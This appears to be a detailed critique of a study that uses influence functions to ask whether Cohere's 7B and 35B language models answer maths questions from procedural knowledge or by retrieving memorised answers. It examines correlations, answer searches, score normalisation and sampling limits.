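The appendix prints several pairs of queries together with their correlations. In one pair, the 35B model found the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) and the slope of the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64). Both answers state that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, repeat the two points, and substitute them into the formula:

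(19 − 62) / (95 − 94) = −43 / 1 = −43

(64 − 20) / (94 − 90) = 44 / 4 = 11

The correlation between the two lists of scores is 0.89. The answers have no subtraction or division in common, so a document containing a step from one answer would not directly help with the other question. If much of the influence came from memorised steps, a correlation this high would be surprising. But the two completions are identical apart from the numbers, down to the line breaks, which could also raise the correlation.

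The scores for another pair of questions have a correlation of 0.55. One line passes through (62, 31) and (61, 53), and the other through (79, 47) and (80, 25). Both have a slope of −22, and both answers end with the same division, −22 / 1. These questions use the same procedure as the other pair and share more numbers, yet their scores are much less alike, with shared variation of 30% instead of 79%. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to formatting, because one of the two answers has fewer line breaks.

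The paper attributes the 0.55 pair to the 7B model, but that label may be wrong. The study scored only one completion per query, yet elsewhere in the appendix the 7B model's answer to the question about (79, 47) and (80, 25) is a numbered list with different wording. The answers in the 0.55 pair read like the 35B model's. If they are, both pairs come from the 35B model, and comparing them is a fairer test of how much formatting matters than comparing pairs from different models.

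The arithmetic pairs with the highest correlations have a different weakness, because their numbers overlap. The questions (5 − 3) * 12 and (4 − 2) * 15 have a correlation of 0.94, and both require multiplying 2 by something. A page with the two times table could supply the answers to both, which would be retrieval. In the pair with the highest correlation, 0.96, both questions involve subtracting 4 and then multiplying by 7. Such overlaps are hard to avoid among 20 questions that use only numbers from 0 to 20.

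Formatting can also produce a high correlation without any shared procedure. On the 7B model, a question about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the common name for a housefly larva have a correlation of 0.63, the highest for any two factual queries. The two share no fact, but both are "what" questions, and both completions repeat the question as a sentence and put a one-word answer in quotation marks. Their correlation is higher than the slope pair's 0.55 and about twice the 7B model's average for slope questions.

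Answers with similar wording aren't always influenced by the same documents. The 35B model answered a question about the Crab Nebula and a control question about a fictional Goat Nebula in almost the same words, but the correlation between their document influence scores was −0.03. For two of its short factual answers, about the villain in *Othello* and the smallest member of the camel family, the correlation was only 0.08.

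The paper cites one more pair of questions as evidence that formatting is not the full explanation. On the 35B model, the documents' influence scores for a control question that gives a line's slope as 6 have a correlation of 0.35 with their scores for one that says there are two bananas on a tree. The model answered the first with a paragraph about slopes and the second with a single sentence. This is evidence against formatting as the full explanation, but it doesn't support procedural knowledge, since neither question needs a procedure. The correlation was about 0.2 among positive scores and 0.44 among negative ones, and the paper suggests that some documents may generally make completions of this type less likely.

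In their web post, Ruis and colleagues conclude that a combination of procedure and formatting drives the strong correlations, which are generally highest when both match. The examples support this, but the study cannot measure how much each contributes. The controls share the vocabulary of the real questions, but their answers are laid out differently. Even the control answer that includes part of the slope procedure has an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions, so stating it in words was not enough to make the scores similar.

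A method that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar could separate the effect of shared procedure from that of shared formatting. They took pairs of almost identical sentences, one correct and one incorrect, from existing test sets, and ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. The influence of anything the two versions shared should largely cancel out. For a slope question, the incorrect version could be an answer with the same layout that divides the change in x by the change in y. If the differences in scores still correlated across slope questions, formatting could not be the reason.

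Sindlinger and colleagues also warn that a high score may come from a feature that tends to occur alongside the one being studied. They cite 2026 work by Kowal and others, who found that the examples with the most influence on a model's loss tend to relate to general concepts in a query rather than the specific trait under study. The Cohere scores measure influence on log-probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed.

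### What the correlation measures

The influence formula suggests why shared wording has such a strong effect. Write A for (G + λI)⁻¹, so that a document's score for query q is −∇f_qᵀ A ∇L. For two queries, p and q, the average product of their scores over all the documents is:

∇f_pᵀ A C A ∇f_q

C is the table of average products of document gradients. For a model whose predictions match its training text well, C is close to a multiple of G. If the damping is also small, A nearly cancels C, leaving a multiple of:

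∇f_pᵀ A ∇f_q

This is the influence formula with one completion in place of the document. The correlation between two queries is therefore roughly the influence one completion would have on the other if it were added to the training data, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The 5 million documents are mainly a way to measure this influence. The study's approximations, such as splitting the curvature tables into blocks and mixing fine-tuned and base models, make the relationship less exact.

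Training a model on one answer to a slope problem should make another answer with the same sentences more likely, however the model learned to find slopes. A high correlation shows that two completions depend on the parameters in similar ways, but not which documents shaped those parameters. The correlation would be about as high if the documents had taught the model how to write out solutions rather than how to find them.

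Tokens to which a model assigns low probability contribute most to the gradient, because there is more room to raise their probability. In a formulaic answer to an easy question, these tokens may well be part of the wording, since a model that can do the calculation will assign the digits a probability close to 1. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the numbers seemed to have little effect on the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which the scores mostly leave out, may determine the numbers. If so, the correlations reflect the text around each calculation more than the calculation itself.

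### Two models, two rankings

The 7B and 35B models were given 36 of the same prompts, 20 about slopes and 16 factual. For each prompt, the researchers correlated the two models' scores for the same documents. The average correlation was 0.02, or 0.03 for the slope questions alone. The highest, 0.19, was for a question about the capital of Belgium, and all the others were below 0.11.

Cohere trained both models on the same data, so Ruis and colleagues conclude that the 7B and 35B models rely on very different documents and that the same document influences each model very differently. They connect this to the finding by Grosse and colleagues that influence becomes more abstract in larger models.

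The mismatch between the models may also arise because the scores for individual documents are unreliable. Differences in the models' answers could account for part of it, since formatting alone can lower a correlation a good deal, but the correlation for the Belgium question was only 0.19 even though both models gave exactly the same answer. Purely random errors in the scores would not be a sufficient explanation either, because they would also lower the correlations within each model, which reach 0.96. To explain both results, the errors would have to affect similar queries in the same way within one model and differ between models.

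Documents with unusually large gradients could cause errors of this kind. On the 35B model, the most influential document for one slope question was a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse as seen from an island in Kiribati. This was the only query with an unrelated document at the top, but Ruis and colleagues saw other seemingly irrelevant documents in the 35B model's rankings and none in the 7B's. Earlier research also found that, for large models, influence functions sometimes pick out unrelated documents with large gradients. It is unclear whether those documents are noise or have a real effect that no one understands. Ruis and colleagues argue that noise can't easily explain the differences between factual and slope questions, because it should affect both equally, but that argument does not apply to the comparison between models.

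Another possible cause is randomness in training, which can change a document's effect even between models of the same size. The study compared one 7B model with one 35B model, so it is unknown whether document influence would have been more similar between two 7B models.

Some of the study's results suggest that the models agree more than their average correlation of 0.02 indicates. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 different documents in the top 100 rankings that show how to calculate a slope. Eighteen appeared in the 7B model's rankings and eight in the 35B's, so at least six must have appeared in both. The two models' most influential documents also came disproportionately from the same kinds of sources. Documents about slopes are a tiny fraction of the 5 million sampled, so the models could agree on them while the correlation over the whole sample stayed close to zero. The high correlations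 within each model cover the same 5 million documents, so they are also weak evidence about the few that teach the procedure.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether data affects small and large models alike. They trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by data-selection methods, and measured every model's loss on six sets of test text. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter model, even though the smaller model took 1/175 as much computing power to train. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, matched the largest ones well on four of the tests but less well on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The agreement was also weaker for many individual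 SQuAD questions than for the test as a whole.

The largest model in that comparison has 13 times as many parameters as the 57-million-parameter model, whereas the 35B has only five times as many as the 7B. If the result carries over to models as large as Cohere's, the 7B and 35B should respond similarly to a change in the mix of training text. But replacing an entire dataset is a much bigger change than adding a 512-token document, so the two models could still differ on almost every individual document.

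Khaddaj and colleagues also studied the influence of individual training examples on image classifiers. They estimated each training image's influence with TRAK, a method related to influence functions, and used the estimates to predict how the largest model would perform after training on random subsets of the images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the real results when the estimates came from the largest model, and at least 0.19 when they came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. The most helpful and most harmful training images for a given test image also overlapped considerably across model sizes.

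These results support the view that the mismatch between the Cohere models comes largely from the influence scores, because they show influence carrying over between models that differ far more in size than the Cohere models do. The evidence is indirect, since the classifiers are much smaller than either Cohere model and were trained on images. A correlation of 0.21 is also low, which Khaddaj and colleagues put down to the limits of current attribution methods and to randomness in training. The estimates only weakly predicted the effects of retraining, even for the model that produced them.

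## Whether the models relied on documents containing the answers

If a model retrieves an answer, it must have seen that answer in training, so documents stating the answer should rank high among those that influenced its completion. Ruis and colleagues searched the top-ranked documents for the answers. They also compared how strongly documents influenced factual and reasoning completions, because they expected retrieval to depend heavily on a few specific documents.

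### How the search worked

For each query, the researchers searched the top 500 documents (0.01% of the sample) in the rankings corrected for gradient size.

The researchers first searched the top 100 documents for keywords. For factual questions, they wrote broad keyword lists by hand. When the question asked for the world's smallest mammal by body length, the list included "bee", "bat" and "small" as well as the answer, "bumblebee bat". For maths questions, a program generated the list. For 5x + 21 = 91, the list included the solution, each step in symbols and in words ("91 minus 21 is 70"), and bare numbers such as 5 and 14. Any document containing a 5 therefore counted as a hit, so the researchers read the hits to see which ones contained the answer.

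They then gave all 500 documents to Command R+, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, one at a time and together with the question. The model had to state whether the document contained the answer and, if so, copy out the passage. The researchers checked its hits by hand. Command R+ found every answer the keyword search had found, as well as others.

The instructions let Command R+ accept a step written in different forms. For 4 + 2 = 6, it could accept the sum in words or inside a story, 2 + 4 = 6, (4 + 2) * 9 = 6 * 9, or 4X + 2X = 6X, but not the rearrangement 6 − 2 = 4. A factual question needed its whole answer in one document, but the steps of a maths question could be spread over several. If one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 * 7 = 21, the researchers counted (7 − 4) * 7 as answered. A strict definition of an answer is therefore unlikely to explain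 a low count for the maths questions.

### What the search found

| | Factual, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Factual, 35B | Reasoning, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reported by the study | 55% | 7.4% | 30% | 0% |
| Queries behind that share | 11 of 20 | 2 of 27 | 6 of 20 | 0 |
| Share of all 40 queries | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Answers found, counting repeats | 30 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The paper presents the percentages as shares of the factual and reasoning queries, but Ruis and colleagues explain in their web post that the percentages cover only the questions the model got right. The search found answers to two of the 7B model's 40 reasoning questions, which is 5%. The reported figure is 7.4% because the model apparently answered only 27 of the 40 correctly. The factual percentages are out of 20, the number of factual questions each model got right by design. For each model, the search also found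 the answer to one factual question the model got wrong. When the questions it got wrong are counted, the 7B model's figures are 30% for factual questions and 5% for reasoning questions, a gap that is still wide but narrower than in the headline figures.

Leaving out wrong answers is reasonable because the scores measure a document's influence on what the model wrote. If the model wrote the wrong answer, a document containing the right answer should make that completion less likely and so rank low.

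For some factual questions, documents containing the answer ranked among the most influential. The height of Everest appears in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 for the 7B model, and the first of these is a trivia quiz containing almost the same question. The name of the artist who painted 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans appears in five of the top 500 documents, the highest at rank 3. For the 35B model, a pest-control company's page about maggots ranks sixth for the question about the larva of a housefly, although the answer does not appear among the 7B model's most influential documents.

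Some of the answers were in other languages. A Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old American climber gives Everest's height, and a French article about a Belgian political dispute mentions Brussels as the capital. The researchers found 8 such cases for the 7B model and 4 for the 35B, but they probably missed most of them because they found only those where a keyword happened to match. A French page can't rank high for an English question by sharing its phrasing, so these cases suggest that the method detects more than similar wording.

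The two reasoning hits, both arithmetic questions, look less like retrieval. For (5 − 3) * 12, the step 5 − 3 = 2 is in the second-ranked document, a worksheet on the order of operations where 2(5 − 3) becomes 2(2) partway through a longer calculation. The other step, 2 * 12 = 24, is in the document ranked 68th. The worksheet is also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and few of the others can have needed 5 − 3, so Ruis and colleagues reasonably conclude that it was influential mainly for other reasons. By contrast, the quiz with the Everest question is in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions, and it also answers another of them, about the largest ocean.

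Even for factual questions, very few of the top documents contain the answer. The top-500 lists for the 7B model's 40 factual queries have 20,000 entries in total, and the search found answers in about 30 of them. The top 500 contain no answer for nine of the 20 facts that the 7B model recalled correctly, or for 14 of the 35B model's 20. The models must have recalled those facts, so a missing answer is weak evidence against retrieval for any one question. The evidence against retrieval in maths comes from the difference in rates between factual and maths questions. If the 7B model had retrieved its maths answers, and the search had detected this as often as it did for facts, it should have found about 15 of the 27 correct answers instead of two.

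That calculation assumes that retrieved maths steps are as easy to detect as retrieved facts. They may be harder to detect, because the scores cover a completion's stock phrases as well as its numbers. A document that makes "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" more likely can outrank one that contains 3 * 7 = 21, even if the model learned the product by rote. Short factual answers contain fewer stock phrases. Scoring only the tokens that state each result would remove the problem.

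### Whether the answers were there to find

The search would also find no answers if the sample contained none. Ruis and colleagues checked whether it did by running the keyword search, followed by Command R+, on a random subset of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found a document that contained at least one step but was not in the top 500. (The web post gives 13 in one place and 11 in another.) For one question they found both steps. For slopes and linear equations they found only three steps in total.

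The check therefore works for arithmetic but hardly at all for the other two tasks. If the sample contains almost no documents with the steps of a slope calculation, we can't infer from their absence in the top 500 whether the model relies on them. The 35B model's reasoning questions were all slopes and linear equations, so its 0% result, the most striking in the search, has the least evidence behind it.

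Even for arithmetic, a document outside the top 500 may still be quite influential. The researchers give the example of a forum post about a number puzzle, which contains 4 + 5 = 9, a step the model needed for (5 + 4) * 2. The post ranks 2,140th, outside the cut-off but within the top 0.05% of the 5 million documents. The extra full answer they found is a better example of a low-ranking answer, since its two steps are in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. The second document is almost at the bottom of the ranking, so by the study's estimate it made the completion less likely.

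An appendix gives counts of all the documents with answers that the two searches found:

| | Documents found | Ranked near the top | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of reasoning questions, 7B | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Full answers to factual questions, 7B | 73 | 35 | 48% |
| Steps of reasoning questions, 35B | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Full answers to factual questions, 35B | 17 | 15 | 88% |

In the appendix, "near the top" means the top 0.02%, which would be 1,000 documents, while the main text uses the top 500, or 0.01%. The 0.02% is probably a slip, because the web post also gives that percentage for the top 500 when discussing another result.

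The share of documents containing a needed step that are highly influential is almost certainly lower than the table's 21%. The researchers searched the top of every ranking completely but only a subset of the rest, and they don't give the subset's size. If it was a tenth of the sample, each low-ranking document they found would represent about ten. The 7B model's 34 low-ranking step documents would then represent 340, and the share near the top would be 9 of 349, or 2.6%. The same correction to the factual documents gives 35 of 415, or 8.4%. Factual answers would still rank high more often, but both rates would be far lower than in the table.

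Still, 2.6% is 260 times the 0.01% expected if a document's rank had nothing to do with containing the step. Documents with a needed step might rank high because of the step, or because all arithmetic worksheets rank fairly high. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to compare worksheets that contain the needed sum with similar worksheets that contain other sums. The order-of-operations worksheet suggests the second explanation, but it is only one document.

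For the 35B model, four of the seven documents containing reasoning steps ranked near the top, which goes against the overall finding. This is not good evidence of retrieval, because there were so few documents and the researchers' search for them was biased. But it does suggest that the model's 0% depends partly on counting a question only if all its steps turned up.

### How strongly documents influenced each completion

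The second test uses only the documents' scores, not their content. For each query, Ruis and colleagues ranked the documents with positive scores, divided the scores by the number of nats in the completion, and added them up for the top 5%, the top 20% and so on. At every point in the ranking, the total was higher for most factual questions than for the reasoning questions. It also varied much more among the factual questions than among the reasoning questions. The pattern was the same for negative scores, and both differences were larger for the 35B model.

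The researchers conclude that the models rely less on each individual document when they reason than when they answer factual questions. They take the variation in influence as a sign that factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not include. Both conclusions depend heavily on dividing each document's influence by the information content of the model's answer, measured in nats.

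The nats of a completion are the sum of the nats of its tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Take an invented reasoning answer of 60 tokens, in which ten are choices of wording with a probability of 0.5 and the other 50, including all the digits, have a probability of 0.99. It has 7.4 nats, and 6.9 of them come from the wording. Now take a short factual answer that the model gives with a probability of 0.8, which is 0.22 nats. Suppose a document raises the log-probability of the reasoning answer by 0.05 and that of the factual answer by 0.01:

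Reasoning: 0.05 / 7.4 = 0.007 per nat

Factual: 0.01 / 0.22 = 0.045 per nat

The document affects the reasoning answer five times as much as the factual answer, but its score per nat is nearly seven times higher for the factual answer.

Normalizing the scores makes sense because a completion with a probability of 0.8 can gain only 0.22 in log-probability before it becomes certain. The score per nat measures the effect relative to this room for improvement. But in a worked solution, most of that room may be in the wording, which has little to do with whether the model retrieved the numbers.

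Longer completions can also have lower scores per nat. A completion's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the gradients of n equally uncertain tokens point in unrelated directions, the magnitude of the sum grows roughly with √n, while the nats grow with n. Influence per nat then shrinks as 1/√n, so a completion four times as long would have half as much, whatever strategy the model used. The real effect is probably weaker, because tokens in one completion are not completely unrelated. It would still tend to lower the scores for reasoning more, because the study's reasoning completions set out several steps, while most of its factual completions are a sentence or two.

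The reasoning questions are much more uniform than the factual ones, which could more simply explain the smaller variation. Similar queries should have similar totals even if the model retrieves every answer.

The control queries provide evidence against the researchers' interpretation. If high influence per nat were a sign of retrieval from training data, the controls should score low, because the model only has to copy their answers from the prompt. But the researchers report in an appendix that both the factual and the reasoning controls had much higher and more variable influence than the real reasoning questions. This suggests that the measure separates worked, multi-step answers from all other completions, and that difference could be due to length and layout.

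In the web post, Ruis and colleagues also compare the two models on shared prompts. For each prompt, they divided the 35B model's scores for its top 50,000 documents by the 7B model's. The average ratio was 1.9 for factual questions and 1.3 for reasoning questions. They take this as a sign that the larger model learns more from the same data, mainly about facts. Among the 50,000 most negative scores, the average ratio was 0.85 for factual questions and 1.53 for reasoning. The larger model may be more certain of its facts, which would raise its scores because they would be divided by fewer nats. But a smaller divisor would also make negative scores larger in magnitude, so it can't be the full explanation. Scores are also hard to compare between models with different parameters and curvature.

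### How concentrated the influence was

Another measure, how a query's influence is distributed among the documents, avoids the problem with nats because dividing all of the query's scores by the same number does not change it. Ruis and colleagues found that the scores near the top of each ranking roughly follow a power law, so a document's score is proportional to its rank raised to a fixed negative power, α (alpha). The more negative α is, the faster influence falls with rank, and the larger the share that comes from the first few documents.

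Influence should be more concentrated when a model retrieves answers from a few key documents than when it applies a general strategy. In the 35B model, influence was more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what a general reasoning strategy should produce. For questions it answered correctly, the average α for the top 500 documents was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts (p below 0.05). For questions it got wrong, the averages were −0.38 and −0.34 (p below 0.1). The 7B model's correct answers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, −0.36 against −0.34, which disappeared when the researchers included its wrong answers.

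The effect is modest, but it counts against one of the study's predictions. With an α of −0.36, the 500th document has 11% as much influence as the first, and with an α of −0.32, it has 14%.

The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it, so factual recall draws on many documents. They point out that the answers to factual questions often appeared several times in the top 500. They note that news and general web pages dominate the pretraining data and are more likely to help with facts than with maths, so useful documents may continue further down the rankings for factual questions.

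This explanation is plausible, but it changes what retrieval is expected to look like. If retrieval can also mean light reliance on many documents, neither result on concentration could have distinguished the two strategies. The explanation also fits poorly with the researchers' interpretation of the variable totals, that factual answers depend on specific and infrequent documents.

Their other suggested explanation for the steeper rankings is noise. The steepest ranking, with an α of −0.45, is for the 35B model's question about the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its top document is the unrelated web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse. A few such documents, with large gradients and no connection to the question, would raise the scores at the top of a ranking and make it look concentrated. The answer search used rankings corrected for gradient size, but the power laws come from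 the uncorrected ones, so they are more susceptible to this problem. If noise does explain the steeper rankings, it also makes the other comparisons based on the 35B model's uncorrected scores less reliable.

### Documents too rare for the sample

Ruis and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to their results. The models may have learned their maths from documents so rare that a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them for all 60 reasoning questions. In that case, influence per nat would be low only because the important documents were missing from the sample, and documents containing the answers might rank high in a search of the entire corpus. Reasoning would then depend on rare, specific text, which is the opposite of the study's conclusion.

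How likely this is depends on what fraction of the corpus the sample covers. Call the fraction f. If a piece of text occurs n times in the corpus, the probability that the sample includes at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table gives the result for three invented values of f, together with the size of corpus that each would imply:

| Copies in the corpus | f = 0.02% (12.5 trillion tokens) | f = 0.1% (2.5 trillion tokens) | f = 1% (250 billion tokens) |
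|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a sampling fraction f of 0.1%, the sample would probably miss a page that occurs 100 times in the pretraining data, and would have about a one-in-three chance of missing one that occurs 1,000 times. So text described here as "rare" can appear hundreds of times in the pretraining data, which may be often enough for a model to memorise it.

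Cohere does not appear to have published the real value of f or the size of the corpus. The researchers took six examples from each training batch, so f is six divided by the batch size, which they don't give. They mention that state-of-the-art models are trained on trillions of tokens, but don't say whether their own models were. Cohere's documentation for Command R refers only to "a massive corpus of diverse texts in multiple languages".

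In its *Command-R* entry, the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no documentation of the pretraining data beyond a dataset name and a size of 200 gigabytes, both from a data statement on Cohere's website. That size probably describes an earlier corpus. In *Please document pretraining datasets*, markding, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked Cohere for details and pointed out that the statement seemed to apply to models several years old. At roughly four bytes per token, 200 gigabytes is also only about 50 billion tokens, surprisingly little for a 35-billion-parameter model released in 2024. If the figure did apply, the study's sample would be 5% of the corpus and would almost certainly include at least one copy of any text that appeared 100 times.

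Newer disclosure rules would not settle the question either. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), which covers a later model, uses a form on which developers choose a size band for their text data. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

Nobody outside Cohere can calculate f, so readers have to judge the objection on the researchers' other arguments. They think it is the less likely explanation and give several reasons.

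The researchers argue that the influential documents are relevant to the questions, and that the sample contains "the answers to many reasoning traces", which don't rank high. For arithmetic this is a good argument. The sample is random, so documents outside it that contain 5 + 4 = 9 should on average have about as much influence as those inside it, which mostly ranked low. But "many" is generous, because the researchers found a complete set of low-ranking steps for only one question and single steps for another dozen. For slopes and linear equations, almost no evidence supports the argument. The relevance of the top documents also doesn't rule out rarer documents with more influence.

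They also point to the correlations between the scores for similar questions. These show that the sampled documents affect two slope questions in similar ways, but the models could still have gotten the numbers from documents outside the sample. A model could learn how to lay out a solution from common text and the individual subtractions from rare text. The correlations would then reflect the layout, and the paired examples suggest that it already accounts for some of them.

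The researchers next argue that the results don't hold for the control queries. This is true of the correlations and helps rule out shared vocabulary as their cause. But it doesn't show whether the models rely on rare documents for real questions, because a model that copies its answer from the prompt doesn't need such documents. For influence per nat, the controls look more like the factual questions than the reasoning ones, which doesn't help the researchers' case.

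The researchers' last argument is probably their best. They think a model is unlikely to learn to retrieve from infrequent data for something as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. Subtractions such as 7 − 4 must be extremely common in any large corpus. Slope questions are less clear-cut, because they subtract numbers up to 100. That gives about 10,000 possible pairs, each of which must occur far less often than 7 − 4. The researchers explain that fewer factual answers turned up for the 35B model because its questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, are more "niche". A step like 62 − 19 = 43 could be rare enough to count as niche too.

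Redundancy is a problem again for common sums. If the model has memorised 3 * 7 = 21, one more copy changes almost nothing, so the answer search would miss it even if the model was retrieving the answer. The Everest question is some evidence against this, because the mountain's height is also a very common fact and documents stating it still reached ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7. But "29,029 feet" has several digits and a choice of units, so the model probably has more left to learn from another copy of it than from another copy of 3 * 7 = 21.

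## What the influential documents contained

The top-ranked documents for the maths questions rarely contained the answers, so Ruis and colleagues looked for other reasons why those documents ranked high. They searched by hand for documents that show how to calculate a slope, had Command R+ label how each top document related to its question, and counted how many of the documents came from each part of the corpus.

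### What counts as procedural knowledge

In their web post, Ruis and colleagues divide procedural knowledge into general descriptions of a procedure, such as formulas and programs, and applications of a similar procedure, such as worked examples. A page with a worked calculation of the slope between two points other than those in the question therefore counts, even without the formula.

Descriptions of a method are clearly procedural knowledge, because a model can't retrieve a numerical answer from a formula that has no numbers in it. Worked examples are less clear, because a step also supplies an answer when its numbers match those in the question. For example, 5 − 3 = 2 shows a model how to subtract when it is calculating (9 − 2) * 4, but gives it the answer to the first step of (5 − 3) * 12.

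This distinction works fairly well for slopes, where two problems seldom need the same subtraction, but badly for arithmetic with small numbers, because a page of practice problems often contains a step that at least one of the 20 questions needs.

The order-of-operations worksheet, which was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, is a borderline case because it contains a stated rule, applications of the rule and small sums. Its solutions name each operation ("Parenthesis", "Multiply", "Divide") and show what is left of the expression afterwards. One of them reduces 8(6 − 2) ÷ 2(5 − 3) to 32 in four steps. A note gives the rule of doing consecutive multiplications and divisions from left to right.

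By the study's definition, this is procedural knowledge. It is harder to say which part of the worksheet, if not the sums, gave it such a high rank. The rule that parentheses come first would help with all 11 questions. The layout would help too, because the model's answers also announce each operation, show its result and finish by stating the answer. All the arithmetic completions printed in the paper use both the rule and the layout, so the worksheet's high rank across many questions could come from either or both.

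The researchers could have tested this by editing the worksheet and scoring it again. One version could keep the layout but do the operations in the wrong order, and another could keep the calculations but run them together as prose. If the worksheet ranked high because of the procedure, the first edit should lower its score much more than the second. This would take little compute, since it means scoring a few extra documents instead of millions. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly edited code used for fine-tuning, removing whitespace, shuffling comments and having another model rewrite programs as pseudocode, to find out which properties of code help a model reason.

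### Documents that show how to find a slope

The slope questions provide the best examples of procedural knowledge. In the top-100 lists, the researchers found 20 different documents that explain how to calculate a slope, seven using code and 13 using equations.

| | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one such document in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Appearances in all the top-100 lists | 38 | 51 |
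| Share of the 2,000 places in those lists | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Different documents | 18 | 8 |
| Average appearances per document | 2.1 | 6.4 |

One of the code documents is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. It first checks whether the line is vertical, in which case the formula would divide by zero. If not, it calculates the slope, m, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, b:

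```
const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1);
const b = y1 - m * x1;
```

One of the maths documents is a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line through points P and Q. It uses letters instead of numbers, and the correct option is the slope formula. Neither document contains any of the numbers in the models' questions, so neither can have supplied a step of an answer. Their wording could still explain part of their rank, because the 35B model's printed answers begin by stating the slope formula.

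The table also shows that the same few documents recurred much more often in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B's. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the higher correlations between the 35B model's slope questions.

The manual search found only about two of these documents in the top 100 for each slope question, but that is far more than chance would produce. Suppose that 5,000 documents in the sample, or one in a thousand, explained how to find a slope, which is probably generous. If rank had nothing to do with content, they would fill about two of the 2,000 top places, compared with the 38 and 51 that the researchers found.

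The researchers do not report how many documents about slopes the whole sample contains or where the others ranked. Searching the whole sample, as they did for the arithmetic answers, would have shown whether documents that give the method are usually influential, or whether the 20 they found are exceptions among hundreds that ranked far lower.

### How Command R+ labelled the top documents

The researchers also gave Command R+ each maths question paired with each of its top 500 documents, and asked how the two were related. Command R+ chose one or more labels from a list, or wrote its own, and justified each choice with quotations. With 20 questions per task, this gave 10,000 question-document pairs for each task and model studied.

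| | Arithmetic, 7B | Slopes, 7B | Linear equations, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label, apart from "other types of maths" | Similar arithmetic on other numbers (4,691) | Similar arithmetic on similar numbers (7,312) | Linear equations that are not solved (13,434) |
| Code that contains arithmetic | 4,038 | 5,035 | 1,417 |
| Maths that carries out the task itself | No such label | 2,490 | 2,415 |
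| Code that carries out the task itself | No such label | 1,633 | 475 |
| Superficial similarities | 1,391 | 2,222 | 1,105 |

In the last column, "the task itself" means solving an equation of the same form as the question. The count of 13,434 exceeds the number of pairs because the researchers merged two labels that Command R+ could give to the same document.

For arithmetic and slopes, these counts support the view that the influential documents mostly contain similar calculations. For linear equations, the most common label describes documents that contain equations but don't solve them, which doesn't demonstrate a procedure even under the study's broad definition. Command R+ found the right kind of equation being solved in maths for only about a quarter of the pairs. This matches the weak correlations between the linear equation questions.

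The researchers dropped one label, "reasoning traces", from the results. It was meant for documents that explicitly give several steps towards an answer, but Command R+ applied it to almost every document, including some with no step-by-step reasoning. Dropping it was sensible, but it was the most direct test of a claim the paper still makes, that the influential documents often do "a similar form of step-by-step reasoning". The remaining labels show that the documents use similar operations. Outside the slope task, which has extra labels for explanations in words, they give little evidence of whether the documents set out their steps.

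If Command R+ overused one label, it may have overused others. It found maths that calculates the slope between two points in 25% of the 7B model's pairs, and code that does so in 16%, but the manual search for slope documents found the method in 1.9% of the places in the top 100. Part of the gap may come from different criteria, since Command R+ could count a page that works out one particular slope, while the researchers seem to have looked for general formulas and programs. That explains less of the gap for code, because a program that finds a slope normally contains the formula. The manual search probably missed many documents, and Command R+ probably labelled too freely. In the web post, Ruis and colleagues reproduce a document that Command R+ twice labelled as containing unsolved linear equations, although it clearly contains only inequalities.

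A larger problem is that the researchers report labels only for the top 500 documents for the reasoning questions, and had none for random documents or the bottom 500 in each ranking. We can't tell from the counts which features set influential documents apart, because "superficial similarities" or "code that contains arithmetic" might be almost as common elsewhere in the rankings.

### Code at both ends of the rankings

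Cohere's training data combines several datasets, including Wikipedia, code, StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites, many about programming, maths or science) and one called Math & Trivia. For each source, the researchers divided its share of the top-ranked documents by its share of the training data. A result of 1 means the source appears as often as it would in a random selection.

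For reasoning questions, StackExchange's share of the top 50 documents was 50 times its share of the training data for the 7B model and 62 times for the 35B. Math & Trivia's share was 24 and 21 times as large. For factual questions, the leading sources were Math & Trivia, at 27 and 16 times their share of the training data, and Wikipedia, at 5 and 6 times. Among documents ranked 5,000 to 50,000, code from other sources had about twice its training-data share for reasoning questions and about half for factual questions.

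These ratios don't show how many documents came from each source. A source can't fill more than 100% of the top 50, so a ratio of 62 means that StackExchange made up at most 1.6% of the training data. Code is usually a much larger part of a corpus. If it made up 17%, as in the training data for Meta's Llama 3, a ratio of 2 would mean that about a third of the documents at that depth were code.

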